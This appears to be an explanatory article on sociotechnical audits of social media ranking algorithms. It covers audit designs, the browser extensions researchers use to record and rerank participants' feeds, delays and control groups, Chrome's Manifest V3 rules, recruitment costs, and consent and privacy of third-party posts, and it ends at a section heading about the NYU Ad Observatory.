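# Sociotechnical audits of recommendation and ranking algorithms in real users' browsers: design and methods

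## What a sociotechnical audit is and what other audits leave out

A sociotechnical audit is a study of a deployed algorithm together with the people who use it. Researchers recruit consenting participants, record what the algorithm shows them, then change what they see and measure how they respond. The algorithms covered here rank and recommend content, filling social media feeds, ordering search results and picking advertisements. Researchers can run these audits without the platform's help by using a browser extension, a small program that can read and change the pages a person visits once that person has given permission. *Sociotechnical Audits* (Lam, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) defines the method and presents a tool for it. Its premise is that ranking algorithms and their users shape each other, while most existing methods examine only one of the two.

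### How a feed gets made

A platform holds far more items than anyone could look at. All the items it could have shown a user form the inventory, and a ranking algorithm picks from the inventory and puts its picks in order. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the steps in the code that X, formerly Twitter, released in September 2025. When a user opens the For You feed, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A machine-learning model then estimates 15 probabilities for each candidate: that this user will like the post, reply to it, repost it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

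score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Other factors then raise or lower the total. Filters that run before and after scoring remove posts that are more than 48 hours old, that the user has already seen or that have a safety flag. The remaining posts appear on the screen among advertisements.

The weights can change which post ranks higher. Suppose a pleasant post has a 20% chance of a like from some user and a 0.2% chance of a reply, while a provocative post has a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. If likes and replies count equally, the pleasant post scores 0.202 and the provocative post 0.12. But Bekavac and Mayer recount that in 2023 a blogger named Messing found a document in Twitter's first code release that counted a reply 27 times as much as a like. With that weight, the provocative post ranks higher, scoring 0.64 to the pleasant post's 0.254.

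Other large platforms work on much the same principle. YouTube ranks videos by how long it expects a person to watch, and before 2012 it ranked them by clicks. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) explains that platforms use engagement because they can immediately record whether a user engaged with a post. A company may want loyal users or advertising income, but nobody has a good way to measure what one post contributes to either.

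Since the predictions come from past behaviour, the feed depends on the user. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, write the algorithm as an unknown function of signals (S) and history (H). S is what the platform can see or infer about an account, such as age or location. H is every item the platform has shown the account and what the user did with each. The function returns a probability for every item that could come next. H includes items the algorithm selected earlier, which influenced what the user clicked, and those clicks influence what she sees next. People argue over whether YouTube's algorithm pushes viewers into "rabbit holes" or viewers go there by themselves. Narayanan thinks many such effects come from both at once.

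### Why the code does not settle the matter

Most platforms guard their ranking code as a trade secret. X is the exception, but its published code reveals little about how it ranks posts. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places in the roughly 615,000 lines where running code depends on a model, a list or a setting that the release does not contain. The 30 ranking weights all default to 0.0, and X sets the real values elsewhere. An outsider can therefore learn that the predicted probability of a reply enters the score, but not whether a reply counts 27 times as much as a like or not at all. The model that estimates these probabilities is also missing. X published a rewritten version in January 2026, which also appears to lack the weightings, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026). In that piece, Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Hamburg media institute, argues that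 preferences programmers once wrote into the code are now contained in the trained model.

Full disclosure of a platform's code would help less than one might hope. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) observe in *Auditing Algorithms* that no company's code will contain a line reading "if the user is not white, discriminate". A particular algorithm may cause harm only when it runs on particular data. After Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers still disagreed in public about what that part did, and some resorted to running data through it to see what came out.

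An algorithm audit tests a deployed system by varying its inputs and observing its outputs, without access to the code.

### Five designs and one user

The word "audit" here comes from the study of discrimination, not from accounting. In the 1970s, economists at the US housing department developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under different names, such as Emily and Lakisha. Sandvig and colleagues adapted the idea to internet platforms and described five designs. The field has grown since. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, counted 62 algorithm audits, and a 2025 review cited by Bekavac and Mayer covered 176.

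A hypothetical user, Nora, illustrates how the designs differ. She spent the autumn replying to furious posts about an election on a platform that works like X. Her feed has become angrier, and her brother thinks she has too. She wants to know whether the algorithm or her own behavior is causing this, whether a calmer feed would make her calmer, and whether changing her habits would change the feed.

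In a code audit, researchers read the source code. They can learn which factors go into the ranking, but not what the ranking does with Nora's history. Strictly speaking, a code audit falls outside the definition of an algorithm audit just given, because the researchers don't test the algorithm. Code audits are also rare. Only one of the 176 studies in the 2025 review inspected source code, and it dealt with news apps.

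A noninvasive user audit asks people what they saw, or collects records of their ordinary use with their agreement. If Nora handed over her whole feed, the researchers would know what a real person with a real history was shown, but not why, because she differs from the next participant in age, politics, friends and habits all at once, and nobody has varied any of these on purpose. People can also misremember what they saw when they answer questionnaires, which is why Sandvig and colleagues suggested browser plug-ins as a remedy. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) describes such a plug-in, Robin, which copies the traffic between a participant's browser and the internet.

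A scraping audit sends a platform repeated automated requests and stores the responses. This works for pages that don't require an account. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), for example, followed Reddit's r/popular, a trending feed open to everyone, for 11 months. Scraping misses personalized feeds such as Nora's, which exists only for her account.

Sock puppets, which are accounts or scripts that researchers run to imitate users, get closer. Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, ran theirs in pairs. One bot liked posts, followed their creators or watched some videos longer, while its twin only scrolled, and their feeds diverged by more than chance would explain. An auditor could build one puppet that replies to angry posts as Nora does and another that ignores them, to learn how the replies change the feed. This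 isolates the algorithm's response, but only to scripted behaviour, and platforms may shut the puppets down. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that TikTok banned five bots towards the end of an audit and 15 more afterwards. Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X in which a language model, instead of a script, read each post and decided how to act as an assigned persona. These puppets behave more like people, but researchers still have no real user like Nora to ask afterwards how she feels about the other side.

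A crowdsourced audit uses real people instead of sock puppets. Originally, paid or volunteer testers carried out set tasks, such as running the same web search from many countries, and sent in the results. More recent crowdsourced audits also collect what people's own accounts receive, so the auditor can see Nora's real feed alongside hundreds of others. Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced audit was the most promising of their designs. Lam and colleagues note that the auditors usually cannot modify the system, so they cannot see how anyone would respond to a different one. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which covers audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act, makes the related criticism that the dominant methods treat platforms as static systems.

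### Some experimental vocabulary

To test whether a calmer feed would make Nora calmer, researchers have to change her feed, but they cannot observe her over the same two weeks both with and without the change. They therefore compare a group that receives the change with a control group that does not. The control group's results are used to estimate what would have happened to the first group anyway. If the election ends halfway through the study and everybody relaxes, the control group relaxes too, so the researchers do not mistake the end of the campaign for an effect of the feed.

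The comparison is fair only if the groups were alike to begin with. Randomization makes them alike by assigning people to groups by chance, with a coin toss or a computer's equivalent. In a large enough sample, the groups then resemble each other on average, even in unmeasured traits, so a difference at the end that is too large to be explained by chance must come from the change. A study built this way is called a randomized controlled trial, or a field experiment if it is run in a natural setting instead of a laboratory.

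The standard deviation measures how widely answers scatter around their average. It is the square root of the average squared distance between each answer and that average. Before Lam and colleagues changed anything, their 244 participants rated their interest in their own advertisements an average of 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.87. This scatter is wide enough that, if the answers followed a bell curve, about two thirds of them would lie between 2.0 and 5.8. Researchers often express effects in standard deviations to compare results from different scales. On this question, a shift of half a point would be 0.27 standard deviations.

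### An algorithm audit plus a user audit

Lam and colleagues define a sociotechnical audit as an algorithm audit combined with a user audit. The user audit applies the same logic to people, with researchers varying what users are shown and observing how their attitudes and behaviour change.

By this definition, most familiar methods cover only half of a sociotechnical audit. Surveys and interviews can count as user audits if the researchers show people different material and compare their answers, but they do not test the algorithm. Randomized trials and field experiments are full user audits. Lam and colleagues mention a trial that showed crowdworkers differently worded advertising disclosures, and a field experiment in which Facebook's researchers varied the social cues attached to advertisements. Neither design by itself tests what the algorithm delivers and to whom. A/B tests, in which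 a company randomly gives each user one of two versions of a product, come closest. They always test users and can also test the system, so an A/B test may qualify as a sociotechnical audit.

Lam and colleagues propose an audit with two phases of equal length. After signing up and installing a browser extension, participants browse as usual while the software records what the algorithm sends them and what they view and click. This observational phase is the algorithm audit, and the differences among participants provide varied inputs. A midpoint survey then takes baseline measurements. In the second phase, the extension alters pages as people browse normally (an in situ intervention), and a final survey repeats the measurements. The extension imitates a different algorithm by changing what appears on the screen, while the platform's own algorithm stays the same. In their trial, each phase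 lasted a week and the intervention swapped advertisements between randomly paired strangers. People liked the strangers' advertisements less than their own, but warmed to them within days.

In the first week, the extension would record Nora's feed, and she would give a baseline answer about how warmly she feels towards the other party. In the second week, the extension might move the angriest posts to the bottom of each slate, the batch of ranked posts that the platform sends to her browser at once. The final survey would show whether her feelings had changed, which none of the five older designs can do.

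The design can also show how the algorithm reacts to changes in a user's behaviour. Suppose that Nora, seeing fewer furious posts, replies to fewer of them. Her history on the platform changes, and the following week's slates may change with it. The extension can save each slate before altering it, much as the software of Lam and colleagues stored the original advertisements next to their replacements. A sock puppet can also reveal how an algorithm responds to behaviour, but researchers write that behaviour in advance, whereas Nora changed hers because her feed was different. Lam and colleagues cite an experiment of this type by J. Nathan Matias, who encouraged people to fact-check articles and then examined how their changed behaviour affected the recommendation algorithm.

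The two-phase plan lacks a control group whose pages stay unchanged for the whole period. Everyone goes through both phases, so the main comparison is between participants and their earlier selves. The advertising study randomized who swapped with whom, but not who got the intervention. If the election had ended in Nora's second week, an auditor using this plan alone could not have separated the effects of the news from those of the reordered feed. An auditor can easily fix this by leaving the pages of a random part of the sample unchanged throughout. The observational half is harder to fix because, as in a noninvasive audit, participants differ in many ways at once, and the auditor cannot tell from a difference between their feeds what caused it.

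### Whether the name adds anything

Lam and colleagues recognize several earlier studies as sociotechnical audits. These include Matias's experiment, an earlier study that audited image search for gender and racial bias and then showed people altered results, and experiments on Rally, a Mozilla project that collected browsing data from volunteers and could make small changes to their pages. Emma Lurie and Deirdre Mulligan used the phrase "sociotechnical audit" in the subtitle of a 2021 study of how people search for members of Congress. The name has only partly caught on since then. Morosini and colleagues list browser-based interventions under "human-based audits", and Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Why am I seeing this*, classify the work of Lam's group as crowdsourcing and object that it takes a lot of time and many participants.

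A sceptic could say that the term "field experiment" already covers sociotechnical audits. What happens to Nora's feed in the second week is a field experiment by any textbook's standard, provided there is a control group, and a new name does not strengthen the inference. Sandvig and colleagues themselves describe the classic audit study as a type of field experiment.

Lam and colleagues reply that an audit differs from an A/B test in its purpose and in who runs it. An audit holds somebody to account against a standard, which may be a law, an ethical principle or a company's own claim, for example that targeted advertising works better. It should preferably be done by independent third parties with no inside access. A company runs an A/B test to learn which of two versions does better on a measure it has already chosen. It needs no hypothesis, and its staff often watch the results come in,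 which is bad practice in a formal trial.

Independence from the platform and an accountability aim separate a sociotechnical audit from an A/B test well enough. They separate it much less clearly from a field experiment, since outsiders run those too, often with accountability in mind. A more useful distinction is that the definition of a sociotechnical audit requires researchers to report on the algorithm as well as on the people. A study that reorders feeds and publishes only the change in attitudes is a field experiment run through a browser extension. To be a sociotechnical audit, it must also establish what the platform was serving, and to whom.

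Independence also has disadvantages. Outside auditors have to pay for participants whom a platform gets for free, and they have to infer what its engineers can look up. Lam and colleagues consider a compromise in which a platform would give auditors a limited interface, or run a study the auditors had designed and hand over the data. They add that auditors still disagree about such arrangements, which may compromise the impartiality expected of an audit.

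## The software that records and alters pages in a participant's browser

A browser extension can record and change a platform's posts once they reach the participant's computer. Auditors also need software to assign changes to participants, store the records and send out the surveys, so most build a small system around the extension.

### The parts of the system

Intervenr, the tool that Lam and colleagues built for their advertising audit, combines a web application, analysis scripts and a browser extension that records and alters pages. They chose the browser because people see much of their digital media there and many auditors already know web programming. They built an open-source ad blocker into the system to find advertisements on any website.

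An extension is a bundle of files. *Social-Annotate* (Najafi, Uluturk and Varol, 2026) describes a typical layout. The manifest file lists the extension's parts and the websites it needs permission to edit. Content scripts run on those websites and can read and change the page. Background scripts keep running outside the page, and a pop-up menu lets the participant switch the extension off.

The web application includes the experiment server, which stores the rules of the study. The server sends each extension instructions on what to collect and which change to make, and saves the results in a database. The advertising audit needed this central control because one participant's browser had to show the ads sent to another's.

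Participants use the same web application to sign up, give consent, link the extension to their account and answer surveys. They can also view and delete anything the extension has collected about them. Auditors have separate pages for admitting participants, releasing surveys and checking who has completed them.

The analysis scripts run on a schedule. A nightly script might download each advertisement's image, since the image's web address may stop working, and a weekly script might extract the text from those images.

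In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) used much the same design to audit X in late 2023. Their extension recorded each tweet that loaded into the visible part of a participant's browser window and altered the home page's code to show only one of X's two timelines.

The Chrome Web Store cannot pass on an identifier during installation, so researchers need another way to link the extension to the right participant. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, use a cookie, a small record that a website leaves in the browser. The participant visits a page on the researchers' server, which saves her details in a cookie, and then installs the extension. The extension opens a second page on the same server and reads the cookie. She only has to click on links, which avoids the mistakes people make when they copy codes by hand.

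### Editing the page after the browser has built it

The browser turns a page into a tree of elements called the Document Object Model, or DOM. Each post is a branch, with smaller branches for the author's name, the text and the number of likes. A content script finds the elements it needs with selectors, which are patterns that match particular elements, and can then rewrite, move or hide them.

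*Outer Limits* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on Old Reddit, the site's earlier desktop design. Researchers use two spreadsheet files to list the posts and comments they want to show. When a participant opens one of the chosen Reddit pages, the extension fetches the content for her experimental group and replaces the post's title, text, image, author, time, vote count and comments. The rest of the page still comes from Reddit.

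Outer Limits also keeps the participant's votes and comments from reaching Reddit. If she votes on an altered post, the extension intercepts the click before Reddit's code runs, changes the arrow on her screen and sends a record to the researchers. This protects Reddit's other users, who never agreed to take part. But Reddit's ranking algorithm then cannot react to what she does, so Outer Limits can be used for a user audit but not for the algorithm half of a sociotechnical audit.

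Participants may behave differently if they notice that a page has changed. Mao and colleagues tested this by showing 219 people two posts from a humour forum, either real or replaced, and warning some of them that the posts might have been altered. Neither the replacement nor the warning significantly changed how unusual people found the pages. A further analysis ruled out average differences of half a standard deviation or more, but the researchers chose that limit after collecting the data, and smaller differences are still possible.

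Social-Annotate covers more sites and can collect data on 12 platforms and alter posts on 10 of them, including X, Facebook and Instagram. The extension sends each post to an outside program, which may be a language model, and displays the version it returns. Researchers can hide the change from participants or give them a button that shows the original. Najafi and colleagues demonstrate the feature with dummy text and have not yet run an experiment on people's reactions.

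### Intercepting the feed before the browser draws it

DOM editing is suited to replacing one post. Piccardi and colleagues recommend altering a whole feed by changing the data before the platform's code turns it into a page. Websites often request this data through XMLHttpRequest, a built-in browser object that lets a page fetch content without reloading. The extension replaces the object's `open` and `send` functions with its own versions.

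The browser keeps content scripts separate from the page's own code, so a replacement made in a content script would not affect the platform's requests. The content script therefore injects a second script into the page as soon as it loads. When Nora opens X, the page requests her posts. The injected script recognizes the feed's address and holds back X's response. It passes the posts to the content script, which sends them to the researchers' server for scoring. The server returns a new order, the injected script puts it into the response, and X's code displays the feed as if X had sent it that way.

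```
when the page loads:
    save the original open() and send()

new open(address):
    remember the address
    run the original open(address)

new send():
    if the address belongs to the feed:
        when the response arrives:
            hold the response
            posts = the posts in the response
            order = scoring_server(posts)
            if the participant is in the control group:
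                order = the original order
            put the posts into the response in that order
            release the response to the page
    run the original send()
```

Nora never sees the original order, and X's own code still displays the feed. The injected script can also read her likes and reposts from the data her browser sends to X, so the researchers don't need to monitor every button. It can also imitate scrolling to collect more posts for reranking. However, researchers have to work out how the browser and the platform communicate, which platforms don't document for outsiders. Piccardi and colleagues have published their code for X, called FeedMonitor, as a starting point for other studies.

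### How long a participant can wait

Holding back the response makes the participant wait. Piccardi and colleagues cite earlier research in which web users readily tolerated waits of up to two seconds, thought less of a site after four, and often gave up or switched tasks at around ten.

X sends about 35 posts per request and loads the next batch in the background while the user is still reading. Nora waits for the scoring only when she first opens the feed, because the server scores each later batch before she reaches it.

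In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, a small language model picked out the political posts, and the much larger GPT then scored them. The feed's first load took about three seconds longer on average. In a survey after the study, 24 of the 1,256 participants (1.9%) mentioned the delay. This suggests the wait bothered few people, but others may have noticed it without thinking it worth mentioning, and anyone who had already quit over a slow feed would probably not have answered the survey.

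Researchers can cut most of the delay by scoring posts simultaneously. If a model takes half a second per post, 35 posts take 17.5 seconds one at a time but about half a second in parallel. Large language models still need a server, but a small model can also run inside the browser, which avoids the time spent contacting a server and keeps the posts on the participant's computer.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a tighter time limit. Its extension reranked feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months, with 9,386 people in the final sample. The server returned every participant's posts after a fixed 500 milliseconds, and the ranking algorithms met that deadline more than 95% of the time. The extension first had to fetch the posts, so the total delay on most platforms was one to two seconds.

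Half a second leaves little time to run a large language model, so the teams behind some of the algorithms ran the slow steps in advance. One algorithm replaced political posts with others that challenged party stereotypes. GPT-4o had already rated the replacements, so when a participant opened their feed, only a fast classifier had to run to find the posts to replace.

Stray and colleagues also worried that people would uninstall the extension if their feeds suddenly became slow, so they raised the delay steadily from zero to 1.2 seconds over each participant's first two weeks, before any reranking began. They also used those two weeks to record normal behaviour as a baseline.

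### Why the control group has to wait too

If only the participants with reranked feeds had to wait, some might get impatient and close the page early. The researchers would then wrongly conclude that the new ranking made people use the platform less. Stray and colleagues found differences in daily use of less than half a minute per platform, so even a slight reaction to the delay could have distorted the result.

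The control group's posts therefore have to take the same route. Stray and colleagues sent them through the same server, which returned them in their original order after the same 500 milliseconds. Piccardi and colleagues suggest running the full scoring for the control group too, then discarding the new order, as in the pseudocode above. The control group then also gets the occasional slow response, whereas with a fixed delay the groups differ whenever an algorithm misses its deadline. But the researchers have to pay for scores they don't use to rerank anything.

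Equal delays make the comparison between the groups fair. But everyone in the study uses a slower site than the general public does, so the total time participants spend on it may not match ordinary use.

### What goes wrong

Platforms redesign their pages without warning, and an extension's selectors may then match nothing. Najafi and colleagues point out that the extension fails silently when this happens, leaving gaps that are hard to detect afterwards. These gaps are especially dangerous in an algorithm audit because a missing record looks just like a post that the platform never showed. If an extension stopped recognizing videos after a redesign, the auditor might report that the algorithm had stopped recommending them.

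Social-Annotate includes a repair program for this problem. It gives a language model a saved copy of the changed page, and the model proposes new selectors. The program tries them in a real browser, submits a test survey and checks that it has recorded the post correctly. A person must approve the repair before participants receive it. Najafi and colleagues tested the program on archived X pages from 2010, 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2026. It got the survey forms working on all five and missed only the posting times on the oldest. LinkedIn's page was too long for the model to process. They did not test the program on live pages where some content appears only after a click, such as Instagram's.

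Interception depends on the format of the platform's responses rather than the page's layout. In the experience of Piccardi and colleagues, that format stays fairly stable for long periods, but they still advise researchers to monitor the extension automatically during a study.

The number of posts in each response also limits what the extension can do. Stray and colleagues reranked the first 50 posts on X and Reddit, but Facebook sends only five posts at a time, and waiting for 50 would have taken too long. The extension fetched ten Facebook posts, displayed them in their new order and then fetched another 35 in the background. It could not move posts between the two groups, so if Nora's angriest Facebook post was among the first ten, reordering could move it no lower than tenth place.

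Posts without words are another obstacle, because the ranking algorithms in that study could process only text. The extension left advertisements and uncaptioned photos and videos where they were and rearranged the other posts around them. For some images, the algorithms could use a written description meant for blind users, which on Facebook was often generated by AI. This kind of software can rerank less of a feed when more of its posts are images and videos without captions or descriptions.

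Long studies also run into software bugs, and Stray and colleagues report several. Before September 2024, their software did not correctly record which Facebook posts people had viewed, so they could not calculate engagement per post seen, one of their planned outcomes. One algorithm did not work for people who used the old twitter.com address instead of x.com until the team fixed it, 16 days after the algorithm started on X. In January 2025, the program that had GPT-4o rate new posts failed for about 16 days, and the group that relied on it received older posts instead. The final survey ran from January 10 to 20, during this failure, so some of that group's answers came while the algorithm was not working as planned.

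### Chrome's new rules for extensions

An extension's manifest also states which version of Chrome's extension requirements it follows. Google announced the change from Manifest V2 to Manifest V3 in 2019. As *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) explains, a V3 extension must contain all its code when submitted to the Chrome Web Store for review, so it cannot download more later. V2 also let extensions stop and alter network traffic with live code, through a function called webRequest. V3 removes this ability, and extensions now give the browser a list of rules for handling traffic in advance, which the browser applies. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), Chrome also limits how many of these rules an extension can have and how complex they can be.

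Feed experiments are still possible under V3, even though a fixed list of rules cannot send Nora's posts to a server and wait for a new ranking. The method of Piccardi and colleagues doesn't need webRequest because it replaces XMLHttpRequest inside the page, and DOM editing doesn't need it either. The ban on downloaded code is also manageable, since a scoring server sends back an order of posts rather than a program. Outer Limits similarly loads its posts from a database, and researchers can change an experiment without rebuilding the extension.

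Lam and colleagues wrote Intervenr's extension for Manifest V2, which Chrome no longer supports, so anyone who wants to use it in a current version of the browser has to adapt it first. Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline* records that Chrome disabled V2 extensions for all ordinary users in July 2025 and that the Chrome Web Store removed the last of them on August 31, 2026. The Next Web's *Google is about to disable uBlock Origin* reported that Chrome 150, due on June 30, 2026, would remove the last setting that could keep V2 extensions running. New research extensions can still get into the store. Mao and colleagues distributed Outer Limits there for their study in late 2024, almost three years after the store had closed to new public V2 extensions.

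The advertising audit could be harder to repeat because it relied on an ad blocker, and V3 restricts ad blockers in particular. Extension developers disagree about how much blocking power their extensions have lost in practice. An auditor could run the study in Firefox, which kept the older function, but would have to find participants who use Firefox. For feed experiments, V3 seems to have required researchers to rewrite some code but left both main methods available.

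### Reaching phones

None of these extensions can alter the official apps on a participant's phone, where most social media use happens. *Alexandria* (2025), an extension that reranks feeds by values the user chooses, also had to be limited to the web versions of platforms.

Piccardi and colleagues explain that phones are difficult because many apps use certificate pinning, meaning they accept a connection only if the server presents a specific digital certificate. A research program placed between the app and the platform does not have that certificate, so it cannot read or change the posts. Researchers could modify the app, but this may break the platform's terms of service, and the app stores do not allow unauthorized copies.

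A more practical option is to build a new app that opens the platform's mobile website in a browser window. The researchers control that window, so they can inject nearly the same code as on a computer. They can usually give an Android app to participants directly. On iPhones, they would probably have to use TestFlight, Apple's system for trying out unfinished apps, and Apple might still reject the app. Participants also have to use it instead of the app they are used to. When Piccardi and colleagues were writing, Microsoft's Edge browser for phones had begun to support some extensions, but only in test versions.

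Open platforms avoid the problem by letting outsiders supply parts of the service. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers can run their own recommendation systems, moderation services or apps on a network such as Bluesky. Because a server does the ranking, a reranked feed can also reach people on their phones, and researchers don't have to decode page layouts or intercept responses. But such an experiment tests the researchers' own algorithm on people who have chosen Bluesky. It cannot reveal what X or Facebook shows its users, so an auditor of those platforms still needs the extension.

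## Recruiting participants, protecting their data and the auditors' legal position

A browser extension can collect data only from people who install it, and most people who hear about a study never do. Losing people at any stage raises the cost of recruitment, and those who stay may differ from those who leave.

### Two recruitment funnels

Lam and colleagues wanted at least 200 people for their advertising audit, a number based on pilot data. They posted a one-minute screening survey on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 5,600 people completed it. Participants had to be adults in the United States who regularly used a computer and browsed mainly with Chrome, and 1,310 people qualified and signed up. The researchers admitted 600 because they expected many to drop out. They took all 247 applicants who did not identify as white and drew the rest at random from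 the white applicants while balancing the genders. Only 402 of the 600 completed the set-up, and 244 finished the study two weeks later.

After the set-up, the study lost only 32 participants because they did not complete a survey. It lost another 126 during the two weeks of browsing because they did not keep the extension running or saw too few advertisements to continue.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the six-month experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X, needed far more people because Stray and colleagues were comparing five ranking algorithms with a control group and expected small effects. They hired more than a dozen market research firms to show a screening survey to as many people as possible.

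| Stage | Advertising audit | Prosocial Ranking Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Took the screening survey | 5,600 | 255,449 |
| Qualified and expressed interest | 1,310 | 90,700 |
| Installed the extension | 402 (of 600 admitted) | 17,095 |
| Still taking part after a week | 344 | 9,386 |
| Answered the last survey | 244 | 3,739 |

Recruitment for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge cost more than $400,000, or at least $43 for each participant who stayed a week and at least $107 for each final survey. Over 80% of the money was spent on finding people, and the rest on paying them for surveys. The cost per usable final survey is probably higher, because some of the recorded responses seem to fall outside the final sample. Stray and colleagues report that about 5,000 people, 53% of the sample, answered at least one of the two later surveys, yet they count 5,700 responses to the first of those surveys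 alone.

Lam and colleagues paid participants 25 cents for the screening survey and $10 each for the set-up, the midpoint survey and the final survey. If they paid everyone who completed a step, they spent about $11,050, or $45 per person who finished, not counting Prolific's fees or the researchers' own time. Their participants had to take part for only two weeks, so the two studies' costs are not directly comparable.

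Stray and colleagues think they lost some participants needlessly. They promised $5 for each of two surveys that were months away, and many participants wrote to ask when they would be paid. This confusion may explain why so many removed the extension straight after installing it. In another long study, the researchers would explain the payments more clearly and email participants monthly about when to expect the next survey. They also doubt that anyone could recruit much faster, even with more money, because for a few weeks they used nearly all of the American market research industry's capacity.

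### Who installs an extension

The last question of that screening survey described the study and asked whether the person was interested, so everyone who passed had already said they were interested. Among the firms that used this survey, only about one in six of those people installed the extension. At CloudResearch, a self-service research platform, 66% of the people who passed installed it, compared with 11% at some of the market research firms. But CloudResearch supplied less than 2% of the people screened.

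The final sample was 65% white and 53% female, 43% had a college degree, and 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Participants had to estimate that at least 30% of their social media use was on a computer. About half said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, but the median participant with a record for X spent only about 13 seconds a day on it in the browser before the intervention. The extension had little opportunity to change what such a person saw.

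Researchers can correct some of this imbalance by weighting, which means counting the answers of underrepresented groups more heavily. Weighting works for traits that a survey has measured, such as education or party, but does not help much with trust. The screening text named the University of California, Berkeley, and asked people to let its researchers collect data and change their feeds. People who distrust universities, worry about privacy or use a computer managed by their employer were presumably less likely to agree. A study of political hostility may therefore lack some of the people it most needs. Nora would take part only if she read X in Chrome on her own computer and was willing to answer surveys for small sums and let researchers reorder her feed.

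Dropout rates did not differ detectably between the groups in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. This supports comparing the groups, but it does not make the sample representative of the public.

### Sharing the cost through standing panels

A standing panel recruits people once and uses them in many studies. If four studies had shared the participants of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, each would have paid about a quarter of the recruitment cost, plus its share of the cost of replacing people who left. Panels have a drawback for testing interventions, however, because a participant whose feed one team has just altered for months brings that exposure into the next team's study.

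Mozilla's Rally, which opened in 2021, was a panel whose volunteers chose which studies to join. Because Rally worked in Firefox, Lam and colleagues suggested it as a way around Chrome's new restrictions on extensions, but Mozilla has since closed it.

The National Internet Observatory at Northeastern University in Boston is a larger project, built with a grant of about $15.7 million from the US National Science Foundation. Its team described the design in 2024. Participants install a browser extension, a phone app or both, and answer surveys. Approved researchers can apply to work with the processed data under technical and legal safeguards. Because it covers phones, the Observatory can record some use that browser extensions miss. It was designed to observe feeds rather than change them, so it can supply the algorithm half of a sociotechnical audit but not the user half. An auditor who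 wants to rerank feeds still has to recruit participants or find a partner with a suitable panel.

### Consent and the right to delete

University researchers normally need approval from an ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States. The board checks that participants know what the study will collect, what risks they run and how they can leave. In the advertising audit, participants could leave at any time by removing the extension and logging out, and they could use an incognito window for browsing they did not want recorded.

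Of the 244 participants, 62 (25.4%) used the option to delete advertisements from their records, and the software logged only how many items they removed. They deleted a median of nine advertisements each, and on average 4.1% of what the study held on them.

So few deletions could hardly have changed the overall results. They could matter more in a study of a rare and sensitive subject, such as advertisements for addiction treatment, because people are likely to delete those items and the researchers would not know what was missing. The other participants may also not have been comfortable with everything in their records, since the study collected about 1,290 advertisements per person who finished and few people would look through that many.

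### Friends and strangers in the feed

Nora can consent to the collection of her own clicks, but most of her feed is other people's posts. If her brother shares a photograph of his child with friends only, an extension that copies her feed copies the photograph too. He has not agreed to take part and probably does not know the study exists. Stray and colleagues collected 196 million items that participants saw, about 21,000 per participant, and no research team could ask every author for permission.

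Under US research rules, a person counts as a human subject if researchers obtain identifiable private information about them. A senator's public post is not private information, but a post restricted to friends may well be. An ethics board can waive consent if the risk is minimal and asking everyone is impracticable. Researchers in Europe must also comply with the General Data Protection Regulation. Nora's consent cannot cover her brother's data, so the researchers need another legal basis for using it, such as research in the public interest. They must also inform him unless this would take disproportionate effort.

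An auditor can reduce the problem by collecting less data. The extension can skip private messages and closed groups, replace names with codes, score posts inside the browser and store only the scores. Each measure also limits the audit. For example, a researcher who keeps only a post's anger score cannot check later whether the model scored the post correctly, or use the old records to answer a new question.

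Interventions add a further risk when they move posts from one feed to another. Piccardi and colleagues list other participants' feeds as one source of posts to insert, and warn researchers not to expose private or sensitive material this way. A friends-only post would reach people its author had excluded. Targeted advertisements carry a similar risk, since a stranger who saw a week of advertisements for fertility clinics could infer a lot about the person who originally received them.

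### What participants can know about the change

If researchers tell participants that they will hide angry posts to test whether this makes people feel warmer towards the other party, some might report warmer feelings because they think the researchers want to hear it. But hiding the posts without telling participants changes what they read without their consent. In 2012, Facebook researchers changed the emotional tone of 689,003 users' feeds without specifically asking them, which caused an outcry when the results were published in 2014.

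Stray and colleagues disclosed only part of their plan to participants. In the screening text, they wrote that the researchers wanted to "make small changes to which content you see on social media", but they did not mention polarization or explain what the changes would be. Participants also did not know which group they were in. Because everyone had read the same text, knowing that something might change could not by itself produce a difference between the groups.

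A general warning also seems to do little harm to the experiment. It made no significant difference in the Outer Limits test on Reddit described earlier. But that test covered only two posts, and a participant who spends months with an altered feed has more chances to notice a pattern.

Researchers may withhold the hypothesis, but they should disclose any risk that could affect someone's decision to take part. This matters most when they expect an intervention to make the feed worse. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, one group saw more posts with anti-democratic content and reported more negative emotions as a result. Researchers should at least tell participants in such a study beforehand that their feed may become more upsetting. A debriefing at the end can explain the hypothesis and let participants withdraw their data, but it can't replace that warning because they have already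 seen the posts.

### Facebook against the NYU Ad Observatory

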